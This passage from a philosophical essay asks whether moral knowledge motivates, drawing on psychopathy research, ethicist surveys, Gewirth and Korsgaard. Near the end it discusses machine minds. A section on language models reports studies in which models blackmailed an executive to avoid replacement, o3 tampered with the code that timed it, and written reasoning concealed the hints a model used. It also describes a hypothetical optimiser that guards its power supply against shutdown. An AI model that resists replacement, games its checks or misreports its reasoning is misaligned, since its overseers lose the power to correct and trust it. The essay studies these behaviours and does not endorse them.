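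Christine Korsgaard replies that the world is full of people and other animals, and that these are entities that can tell us what to do and make us do it. This is true in an everyday sense, but it does not help much with the amoralist. His victims can tell him to stop, and he can fully understand them without having any inclination to stop.

Most realists answer instead that Mackie asks too much of moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers all reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces *overriding* motivation. A realist who rejects that idea but remains a strong internalist still has to explain why moral facts always produce some motivation in those who know them, while an externalist realist does not.

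### Moral facts that need not motivate

Brink, like Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, adopted externalism. In *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, Brink (1984) argues that moral facts can depend on ordinary facts, including physical ones. He also argues that we don't need a special moral faculty, because we can test a moral belief by how well it fits with our other beliefs, moral and non-moral.

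Boyd and Railton say more about what the moral facts might be. In a 1988 paper, Boyd treats goodness as something like health. He says goodness consists of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to support one another. Railton's 1986 account starts from what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. On either account, people can discover moral facts partly by studying human beings. Someone could also know these facts without caring about them, just as a poisoner may know a lot about health without wanting people to be healthy.

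These realists still have to explain why moral beliefs usually motivate people. Brink suggests that most people have some sympathy for others, which gives them at least some desire to act morally. The connection between moral belief and motivation can then be widespread and predictable without being necessary. Railton points to people's wish to justify their conduct from an impartial standpoint. He also asks how we might change our lives so that "moral conduct would more regularly be rational given the ends we actually have". An internalist who thought that moral knowledge was enough to motivate moral conduct would have less reason to ask this.

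Lenman argues that externalists cannot tie morality too closely to human nature. Suppose they say that goodness is human flourishing and that no human being could be indifferent to flourishing. Then someone could be an amoralist only if she failed to realise that what she calls "good" is flourishing. She would pursue the same things as a saint and differ mainly in her vocabulary, so she would not be the sort of person Brink had in mind. To make room for Brink's amoralist, externalists have to accept that someone can recognise what is good for other people, know that this is what morality is about, and still not care.

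Copp (1991), in *Moral realism*, objects that Brink cannot explain the normativity of moral judgements, meaning their apparent authority over what we do. Someone sympathetic to Mackie could add that most people believe moral requirements have a power to motivate that does not depend on what anyone wants, so Brink has changed the subject. Brink could answer that people can be wrong about moral requirements and still be talking about them, just as people who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales. This seems a reasonable defence of the existence of moral facts, but it leaves open Copp's question about their authority.

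Externalist realists explain moral motivation by sympathy and other features of human psychology. They can therefore allow that a mind without these features might know everything about right and wrong and still have no motivation to do what is right.

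## Evidence on whether people and AI systems act on their moral judgements

An amoralist sincerely makes moral judgements but has no motivation at all to act on them. One real case would refute strong internalism, but researchers have found it very hard to establish that anyone meets both conditions. Philosophers looking for a case usually start with psychopaths, whom clinicians diagnose from traits such as callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Evidence that people often do what they think is wrong is easier to find, but it counts only against the strength premise.

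### Psychopaths

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested psychopaths' grasp of morality with a task designed for children. Most children learn early that some acts, such as talking in class, are wrong only because a rule forbids them, while others, such as hitting a classmate, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. Blair described acts of both kinds to twenty adult offenders, half of whom scored high for psychopathy. The psychopaths did not distinguish the two kinds, but the other offenders did. If psychopaths cannot tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention, internalists can say that psychopaths never really judge anything morally wrong, so their indifference is not a counterexample to internalism.

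But the psychopaths tended to say that even the breaches of etiquette would be wrong with permission, as if these were moral wrongs too. Blair had expected the opposite error, and suggested that the men were trying to show how well they had learned the rules. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, made this tactic useless by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking them to say which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did.

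Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and Blame*, objects that the task was easier because prisoners were told what proportion of the acts belonged in each category. He adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and that prisoners with the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. A clever prisoner could learn how other people use the word "moral" and sort the acts accordingly, as Smith's blind woman sorts tomatoes with her device. So the result removes Blair's reason for thinking that psychopaths lack moral knowledge, but it doesn't show that they have it.

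Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no criminal record. Some dilemmas involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people, and others involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and their judgements did not differ significantly. A stressful test significantly raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

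The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where a personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. The published figures also contain a mistake. The paper reports that the psychopaths' scores on the diagnostic checklist had an average of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 8.6, which is impossible if all of them scored between the study's cut-off of 26 and the maximum of 40.

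Another problem is that Cima and colleagues asked "Would you do it?", which is about choice as much as judgement, and the two can differ. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that psychopathic traits were associated with different choices but not with different verdicts on what is acceptable. However, Cima and colleagues also asked directly how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, and the psychopaths again gave much the same answers as everyone else.

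Other researchers have found differences in judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that psychopathic offenders were more lenient about accidental harm, and suggest that they fail to appreciate what the victim feels. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* similarly links psychopathic traits in members of the public to different judgements about causing people fear or distress. The usual dilemmas may miss such differences, because a person can apply an abstract principle without feeling anything. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an American online study in which psychopathic traits seemed to go with differences in both what people personally found acceptable and what they thought society would accept.

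These findings do not show what psychopaths want. Cima and colleagues infer that the psychopathic offenders were indifferent to morality, mostly from their crimes and their flat response to stress. But the non-psychopathic offenders in the same hospital had committed murders and sexual offences at slightly higher rates, and they are not generally considered amoralists. A psychopath might have a weak desire to do right that nearly all his other desires outweigh.

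### Patients with frontal brain damage

The philosopher Adina Roskies looked for a better case in neurology. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, can leave people's intelligence and knowledge intact but ruin their conduct, a condition neurologists call "acquired sociopathy". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. Patients injured as adults had already had an ordinary moral education, so it is harder to claim that they never learned what "wrong" means.

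Roskies (2003), in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?*, argues that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are counterexamples to any substantial form of internalism, and that internalists can avoid this problem only by weakening their view until it is no longer interesting. On her account, these patients give the usual answers to moral questions but have no motivation to act on them. Part of her evidence is that they lack the normal skin response to emotionally charged pictures.

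Michael Cholbi accepted that patients with ventromedial frontal damage reason normally and understand moral words, but denied that they have moral beliefs. He suggested that they may only reason hypothetically. A person can see that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong too, without believing either. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that this conditional alone doesn't settle whether selling people is wrong. To answer yes, the patient also needs the premise that enslaving people is wrong. If Cholbi calls the patient's attitude to that premise a supposition, he has to explain how an injury turned moral beliefs held for years into suppositions with the same content.

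Cholbi also argued that the patients are bad at working out what other people believe and so may be unreliable about their own beliefs. Roskies replies that Fermat surely knew he believed his theorem, even though he could hardly have attributed that belief to anyone else. Cholbi further argued that we should judge what people believe by what they do as well as by what they say. This is sensible in general, but if the only behaviour that counts against the patients' having moral beliefs is their failure to act morally, the argument assumes the internalism it is meant to defend.

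Roskies proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories of facts and events but still remember much of what happened before the injury. This fits the finding that damage in early childhood prevents people from learning morality. In adults, she thinks, the injury cuts the pathway by which moral thoughts normally trigger emotion and action.

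Leary (2017), in *Defending Internalists From Acquired Sociopaths*, accepts that the patients make poor decisions but denies that they are wholly unmotivated. In her view, they form weaker judgements about what they ought to do and so have weaker motivation, which is overridden by their desire for bigger and quicker rewards. This is a serious problem for Roskies. Someone can lack a skin response and still be motivated, just as people pay their taxes without visible excitement. The patients' judgements are also not entirely normal. Michael Koenigs and colleagues found in 2007 that such patients were unusually willing to endorse directly harming one person to save several.

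Even on Leary's account, the patients count against the view that good conduct follows from intelligence. They can still reason well, but their conduct is impaired, which affects their own interests as well as other people's. If Roskies is right about the pathway, the connection between moral thought and action depends on a piece of anatomy that a mind could lack.

### Ethics professors and their dinner

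Moral philosophers spend their careers studying right and wrong. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust summarise their own research and report that, on average, moral philosophers behave just like other professors. In a survey published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and Rust questioned 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all in the United States. The most striking answers were about eating the meat of mammals, such as beef and pork.

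| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals or snacks per week with it | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to say they had eaten it at their last evening meal. The figures on eating are all self-reports, and some are doubtful. Among people who claimed to eat meat once a week, 21% said they had eaten it at their last evening meal. Even if they ate meat only in the evening, the figure should have been about 14%, or one evening in seven.

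Opinions still made some difference. Across the three groups, 27% of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 47% of everyone else. Much of this difference seems to come from strict vegetarians. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, notes that 78% of those who never ate mammals condemned eating them, compared with 32% of those who sometimes did, but that among people who ate some meat, moral opinion had little if any relation to how much they ate.

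Schwitzgebel and Rust measured one kind of behaviour directly, by sending professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. More than 80% of each group of professors had said it is bad not to answer students consistently. Ethicists who received all three emails answered an average of 1.9, the same as professors outside philosophy. Professors who condemned ignoring students replied to 63% of the emails, compared with 61% for those who did not.

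Schönegger and Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. Vegetarianism was the exception among the issues they studied, because ethicists both held stricter views on it than other professors and reported behaving better. So the gap between opinion and diet found among American ethicists is not universal among moral philosophers.

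An internalist can accept all of these findings, since a philosopher who condemns eating meat but orders a steak may still feel some reluctance. But the findings suggest that moral beliefs are often weak motives, even in people who have thought about them carefully. Socrates would have answered that the steak-eater does not really *know* that eating meat is wrong, and since ethicists disagree about so much, we cannot assume that their expertise amounts to moral knowledge.

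### A class that changed what students bought

Comparing professors cannot show how studying ethics affects people, because those who become ethicists may already differ from others. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for fifty minutes, and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The rest did the same kind of work on charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer, who had taught this material, expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

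Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers matched 13,642 campus food receipts to 495 of the students and looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Only two students were clearly vegetarian, one of whom already was before the class, so the fall came mostly from many students each eating somewhat less meat. It showed no sign of fading over the several weeks the receipts covered.

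The class also changed opinions, since 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But students' opinions predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The true connection is probably stronger, because many students made few purchases, which left their results heavily affected by chance. Still, the class may have changed behaviour partly in ways other than by changing opinions. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some of them told their students so. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought argument might have played a bigger part.

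The result also calls for caution because the authors could not assign students to groups entirely at random. They also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in both groups only 10% of those who used one bought a meal without meat or fish. Too few students used the vouchers for this to count heavily against the main result. In a 2021 post, *Yep, It Replicates!*, Schwitzgebel reported that the effect had appeared again in a study of 730 students in three classes, half of whom also saw a factory-farm video.

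This is good evidence that an hour or two of moral instruction can change what people do, but weak evidence for the motivation premise, because an externalist would predict the same thing. Most students already dislike animal suffering, and a class that tells them how farms cause it shows them how to act on that dislike. Testing internalism against externalism would require teaching the class to people who did not care about animals or about doing right.

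### What ordinary speakers think of the unmoved

Another way to test internalism is to ask ordinary people whether someone with no motivation to act morally can still make moral judgements. In 2002 Shaun Nichols told students about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but does not care. Most said that the man really understood that it is wrong. In 2013 Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund tested several versions of internalism on laypeople and found little support for the most popular ones.

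In 2015, Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues, including Strandberg and Björklund, tried to repeat Nichols's study and got quite different results. They also found that people were more willing to say that an unmotivated person *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is wrong. Someone can understand that an act is wrong in the sense of knowing that it breaks the accepted rules, just as they can understand that a move is illegal in a game they despise. The answers to questions about belief suggested that most people have an at least partly internalist idea of moral belief.

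So the surveys do not support either side's claim that common sense agrees with it. Even if every respondent gave the same answer, we would only learn when people are willing to use the word "believe", not whether anyone can sort acts correctly into right and wrong without caring.

### Models that call an act wrong and do it

Language models can produce moral judgements, and experimenters can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested sixteen models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model manages email for an imaginary firm and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with a system that has a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs,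 GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In some runs, the model wrote that blackmail was unethical before sending the threat.

Anthropic's researchers built the scenario to produce this conflict. They placed the affair and the planned shutdown close together in a small set of emails and removed most of the gentler options, so that the model had to choose between blackmail and failure. They knew of no case in which a model had done this in real use. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work, or of how the models that have since replaced these would behave. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

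METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a less contrived example the same month while testing OpenAI's model o3 on programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, o3 sometimes tampered with the code that measured its speed or found the answer the scoring software had stored. When METR asked afterwards whether the user had wanted this, o3 answered no.

These models' words may not express moral judgements, so their behaviour may not show amoralism or weakness of will. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and people often write "I know this is wrong, but" just before somebody does something wrong. A model trained on thousands of thrillers could produce the phrase because it fits the story. This would be close to Hare's inverted-commas use of moral words, except that the model might not be reporting what others think.

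We also can't assume that the reasoning a model writes down led to its action. In another 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Since written reasoning can be incomplete in this way, it could also include moral remarks that had no effect on what the model did.

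Even if some of these models do judge blackmail wrong, acting against that judgement most of the time would not make them amoralists, just as ordering a steak does not make the professor one. A model that always refused to blackmail would not confirm the motivation premise either. Developers train models both to recognise wrongdoing and to avoid it, so the refusal could come entirely from the training to avoid it.

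## Deriving morality from what it is to be a rational agent

Externalists describe an amoralist who knows right from wrong and reasons well but does not care about doing right. Some philosophers, most of them influenced by Kant, deny that he reasons well. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons has already accepted something that commits them to morality, so the amoralist contradicts himself. If they are right, morality can bind him without depending on sympathy or any other desire that a mind might lack.

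A common modern form of this strategy is constitutivism, which looks for standards that are part of what it is to be an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, contrasts these standards with the rules of chess, which bind only people who have a good enough reason to play. To ground morality this way, constitutivists need to show both that moral rules follow from the nature of agency and that agency is not optional in the way chess is.

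### Kant and the lying promise

The best-known ancestor of these arguments is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Hume had held that reason only serves desire. Kant objected that if moral requirements depended on what people want, anyone without the relevant desire would be exempt. A principle that binds every rational being therefore can't get its authority from desire, and Kant thought the only remaining source was its fitness to be a law for everyone. He concluded that we should act only on principles that we could also will to be universal laws, a requirement he called the categorical imperative.

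In Kant's example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own plan would fail. So he cannot consistently want to carry out his plan and also want everyone to act on the same principle.

But the man doesn't want everyone to act on it. He wants other people to keep their promises so that lenders will go on trusting him, and wanting that isn't contradictory. Kant has to show that reason requires him to choose as if he were making a law for everyone, which the amoralist disputes. In 1788 Kant described our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason", which many scholars take as an admission that he could not derive the law from anything more basic.

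Kant also did not expect cleverness to make people good. He wrote in the *Groundwork* that a scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and later that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent enough. He used "reason" to mean more than skill at getting what one wants.

### Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a moral principle from premises that even a scoundrel would accept. He thought every agent needs freedom and well-being. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choices. Well-being covers life, health, food, protection from harms such as theft, and things that increase what a person can do, such as education. The argument, simplified from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, runs as follows.

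1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I count as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, whatever they are.
3. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
4. So other people should not interfere with them, which is to say that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

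"Good" in the first step means only "worth pursuing", so a burglar counts a successful burglary as good. By the last step, Gewirth argues, the burglar has committed himself to respecting the rights of the people he robs. The resulting rule, which Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own.

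Each step of Gewirth's argument states what an agent must accept from her own point of view, starting from a value judgement she already makes. He does not infer rights from the bare fact that people are agents, which would run into the is-ought gap. So even if every step works, the argument shows that rational agents must *believe* that all agents have rights, not that all agents have them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes no practical difference. It does matter for moral realism, since a belief that nobody can consistently give up might still be false. But the weaker conclusion could be enough to predict how a superintelligence would behave, because a mind that has to believe in human rights might respect them whether or not there are moral facts.

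### From needing freedom to claiming a right to it

Critics have concentrated on two of the steps. The first is the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. Bernard Williams objected in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can want others not to interfere, and resist them if they do, without thinking that they *ought* not to. The burglar needs to stay out of prison and runs when the police come, but he need not think they are doing anything wrong. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right makes sense only where people already have the practice of recognising rights. Without that practice, he wrote, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

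Gewirth answered that an agent who denies having a right to freedom and well-being must think it acceptable for others to take them away. He argued that she cannot think this, because she needs both for everything she wants to do. But "acceptable" can mean either that she is willing to put up with something or that it is permitted. Although the burglar is unwilling to put up with arrest, he can still accept that the police are permitted to arrest him, or have no opinion about what is permitted.

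A defender of Gewirth can reply that the burglar does have opinions about what ought to happen, since he thinks he ought to bring a crowbar, given what he wants. Gewirth held that if I ought to do something, then I ought, by the same criterion, to be free to do it, and nobody ought to prevent me. But this does not seem true of the "ought" that concerns means to ends. A chess player who sees a winning move ought to play it, but her opponent ought to have prevented it if he could.

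### From one agent's right to everyone's

If the burglar does claim a right to freedom and well-being, Gewirth has to show that the burglar claims it *because* he is an agent, and not because of some special feature of his. An emperor might say that he has the right because he is emperor. Gewirth would reply that if the emperor were deposed, he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them. By the earlier steps he would still have to claim the right, so being emperor was never the reason for it. The same reply works for any other special feature, and if being an agent is enough to give him the right, it is enough to give other agents the right.

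The critics answer that at this stage the claim rests only on the emperor's own interests. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will hold only one. Each thinks that, as far as his own survival is concerned, the other ought to let go. Each can also admit that the other has the same ground for thinking this about him. Neither has to let go, because recognising that the other man has a reason to want the plank is not itself a reason to give it to him.

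Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher, collected the published objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) and defended Gewirth against them. He maintains that an agent who rejects the principle contradicts the fact that she is an agent, which would make the principle as certain for her as the law of non-contradiction. His defence is strongest if the agent's original claim is already about how others ought to behave, and not just about what would suit her. If she says without qualification that nobody ought to interfere with an agent, her claim applies to her too. The sailors' claims are qualified, however, and Gewirth's critics think the argument so far justifies only claims of that kind.

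Most philosophers have sided with the critics. In *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, Beyleveld (2012) acknowledges that Gewirth's claim has met "widespread scepticism" and sets out to support the principle without defending that claim.

### What the computer-checked proof assumes

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, the logicians Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) checked a version of Gewirth's argument with Isabelle/HOL, a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines. They first proved that every agent can correctly say, "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." In April 2019 they added a proof of the stronger claim that, from every agent's standpoint, every agent has this right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex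 Ethical Theories*, report that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

Such a check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises. It cannot establish that the premises are true, and Gewirth's own premises turned out not to be enough. In plain language, the main ones that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added were these:

- Being an agent is an essential property of whatever has it.
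- If something is possible, and is good for an agent more or less by definition, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state of affairs is not possible in the circumstances.

They also assumed that any agent could either have or lack freedom and well-being, because in their system nothing impossible or unavoidable can be obligatory.

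The moral conclusion depends mostly on the added premise about goodness. The notes to Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's February 2026 edition describe the premise's "ought" as instrumental, like the burglar's judgement that he ought to bring a crowbar. But their logic has only one basic notion of obligation, which does not record whose ends it serves or who has to comply. From the claim that the agent's freedom "ought to be the case" in this sense, the remaining steps derive an obligation on everybody not to interfere. The step from needing freedom to having a right to it, which Williams rejected, has in effect become a premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller limit this premise to things that are good for an agent by definition, and say it was the weakest they could find. The limit makes the premise more modest, but the burglar could reject it for the same reason as before.

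The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if an avalanche buries a climber so that he cannot move, *somebody* is interfering with him. A logic that represents who does what might avoid this. Benzmüller and his co-authors mention such logics of agency as future work in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), where they also say that the computer helped to find and fix "(minor)" issues in Gewirth's argument. Calling them minor seems too generous. The project is valuable because it identifies what the argument needs, and one of those things is very close to what Gewirth's critics had been denying for decades.

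### Korsgaard's self-constitution and Enoch's shmagent

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) stays closer to Kant. She begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs a reason, which Korsgaard thinks comes from some conception of who they are, such as a doctor or somebody's friend. They could give up any one of these identities but not all of them, because they would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another. They need such identities because they are reflective creatures, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature their humanity. She concludes that anyone who values anything at all has to value their own humanity.

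To extend this to other people, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. When a stranger shouts at his tormentor to stop, the tormentor hears words and not just noise, and in understanding them he takes the stranger to be giving him a reason. This doesn't seem to follow, since he can understand what the stranger wants and why without taking it as a reason to stop. In a commentary published with the lectures, G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on his identity, endorses it, and feels bound by it to do terrible things. Korsgaard replied that his code does give him real obligations, but that he would abandon it if he reflected for long enough. But her argument was supposed to settle whether he would.

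In later work Korsgaard described action as self-constitution, meaning that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles they can endorse. She argued that only someone who follows the moral law fully succeeds at this. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replied to every theory of this type by imagining a "shmagent", a creature very much like an agent but without whatever aim the theory attributes to all agents. If Korsgaard tells this creature that it is not really acting, it can answer, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." Just as the rules of chess bind only people with a reason to play, the standards of agency would bind only those with a reason to be agents. The nature of agency cannot provide that reason, so constitutivists would have to find it somewhere else.

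Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency includes every other activity of this kind, since playing chess, keeping a promise and joining a club are all ways of being an agent. Second, people can stop playing chess to think about whether to play, but they cannot stop being agents to think about whether to be agents, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Even someone considering suicide is looking for a good enough reason. A shmagent who argues with Korsgaard and asks for reasons is therefore already exercising the agency he claims not to care about.

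Enoch returned to the subject in 2011 and was not persuaded, because someone who cannot stop playing a game may still have no reason to try to win it. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), argues that agency can give agents reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Similarly, a man may have had no good reason to become a father but still have good reason to feed his child. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks that both sides have overestimated the objection because they have misunderstood where the standards of agency get their authority.

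Paakkunainen's point seems right and considerably weakens Enoch's objection, but it does not show that the standards of agency are moral. Ferrero says explicitly that he is not trying to derive any particular norm, and some critics think agency is too thin to yield morality. Someone planning a burglary seems to be a complete agent if she weighs reasons, takes the means to her ends and keeps her plans consistent.

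Ferrero also accepts that some beings may be completely indifferent to agency. Such beings are not a problem for constitutivists, because they do not take part in the argument, but they could cause trouble in other ways.

### Kantian and Humean expectations of machines

David Chalmers applied this dispute to superintelligence in a 2010 paper. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, an online summary of the paper, reports that most of his suggestions for giving machines good values assume, with Hume, that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right instead, people would have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but those values would be better the more rational the machine was. That link between rationality and better values is reassuring only if making a machine more intelligent also makes it more rational in Kant's sense, and Kant's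 remark about the nation of devils suggests that a machine could be intelligent without being rational in that sense.

The mathematician and linguist András Kornai built a research programme on the Kantian possibility. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) estimates that safety would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he concludes that no physical safeguard could be reliable enough and that only mathematics could be. However intelligent a machine becomes, it will never square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved this impossible. Kornai wanted a proof of Gewirth's principle that would bind machines in the same way. He claimed that if the argument for the principle proved free of error, then, at least for machines able to understand it, it would override the thesis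 of Bostrom (2012), in *THE SUPERINTELLIGENT WILL*, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

Kornai quotes the philosopher E. J. Bond's complaint that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error, and agrees that this is the point of Gewirth's argument. If wickedness is a kind of incompetence, as Socrates thought, then we can expect more competent machines to restrain less competent ones.

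The comparison with geometry fails, though, because people violate Gewirth's principle every day, while even a machine that ignores the theorem about the circle cannot square it. A proof of the principle would not stop a machine from violating it. It would show only that a machine that did so had inconsistent beliefs. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that we see agents living with it all the time.

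The computer-checked proof also falls short of what Kornai hoped for. He wanted the principle to follow from the rules of deduction alone, so that any system that reasoned well enough would arrive at it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe their work as a first step towards assessing his proposal. They had to add premises about goodness, obligation and interference, any of which a machine could reject while accepting all of logic.

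### Whether the argument would reach an optimiser

The machine that wants to build a solar farm in an inhabited valley satisfies something like Gewirth's second step, because it needs to keep running and to control resources to generate any electricity. Kornai points out that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expect most advanced machines to have such needs. But this machine can meet them without claiming any rights. It can guard its power supply simply because losing power would mean less electricity, and it can regard a person who tries to switch it off as an obstacle rather than a wrongdoer.

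The machine may not satisfy even the first step of Gewirth's argument, in which an agent freely chooses a purpose and judges it worth pursuing. Engineers gave the machine its goal, and it may select whatever action scores highest without judging whether the goal is worthwhile. Kornai says that something without a voluntarily selected goal is an instrument, not an agent, and that Gewirth's argument does not apply to it. Elsewhere he sets a low standard for free choice, suggesting that any machine that fits the technical definition of nondeterministic computation has the essential features of agency. But he also thinks that the main threat comes from semi-autonomous machines, and these are the most likely to fall outside the argument.

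Suppose that the machine does count as an agent, and that it notices an inconsistency between claiming a right for itself and clearing the valley. It has a motive to correct inconsistencies that harm its plans. For example, if it intended both to drain a reservoir and to use the same water for cooling, it would generate less electricity. The inconsistency about rights doesn't reduce the electricity it generates. If it cares about consistency for its own sake, it can either respect the villagers' rights or stop claiming rights for itself. Respecting their rights means giving up the best site, while it loses nothing by dropping its own claim. Gewirth thought that an agent *cannot* drop this claim, but that depends on the disputed step from needing something to claiming a right to it.

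Kornai considers machines that refuse to be rational, and quotes Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to bear the label "irrational" can skip away happily. He proposes competition as a remedy. He hopes for a theorem that any system of reasoning stronger than one that proves Gewirth's principle must also prove it. Machines that respect the principle would then have an advantage over those that reject it, and could restrain them. He describes this part of the paper as speculative. Even with such a theorem, a machine might be able to prove the principle and still not act on it, just as the burglar might.

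A machine moved by the principle would also have to recognise the villagers as agents. Kornai lists this as an unsolved problem, since people have often denied rights to others by calling them subhuman. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's system avoids the problem because it includes the premise that agency is essential, which implies that anyone who counts as an agent from her own standpoint counts as one from everybody's. An engineer would still have to make this true of a real machine.

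How much the villagers would gain depends on what the right includes. In the computer-checked proof, having a right to something means only that nobody ought to interfere with your having it. Kornai likewise expects machines to follow no more than the medical rule "first, do no harm", and says he does not suppose they will work for humanity's benefit. A right to non-interference would be enough to save the valley, but it would not oblige the machine to send the villagers water in a drought.

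According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth's own principle also requires agents to help others obtain freedom and well-being when those others cannot do so on their own and the agents can help without a comparable sacrifice. Almost any help that humans needed would require little sacrifice from a superintelligence.

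## Ayn Rand's ethics among the extropians

Unlike Gewirth, who started from what any agent needs to act, the Russian-American novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982) started from what any living thing needs to stay alive, and arrived at a morality of self-interest. She called her philosophy Objectivism. Many extropians had read her novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), and a few defended her claim to have found an objective basis for ethics.

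### From staying alive to self-interest

Rand gives her main argument in "The Objectivist Ethics", an essay in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964). The philosopher Ole Moen writes in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012) that she wanted to trace the concept of value back to things we can observe, such as a cat chasing a mouse and the mouse running away.

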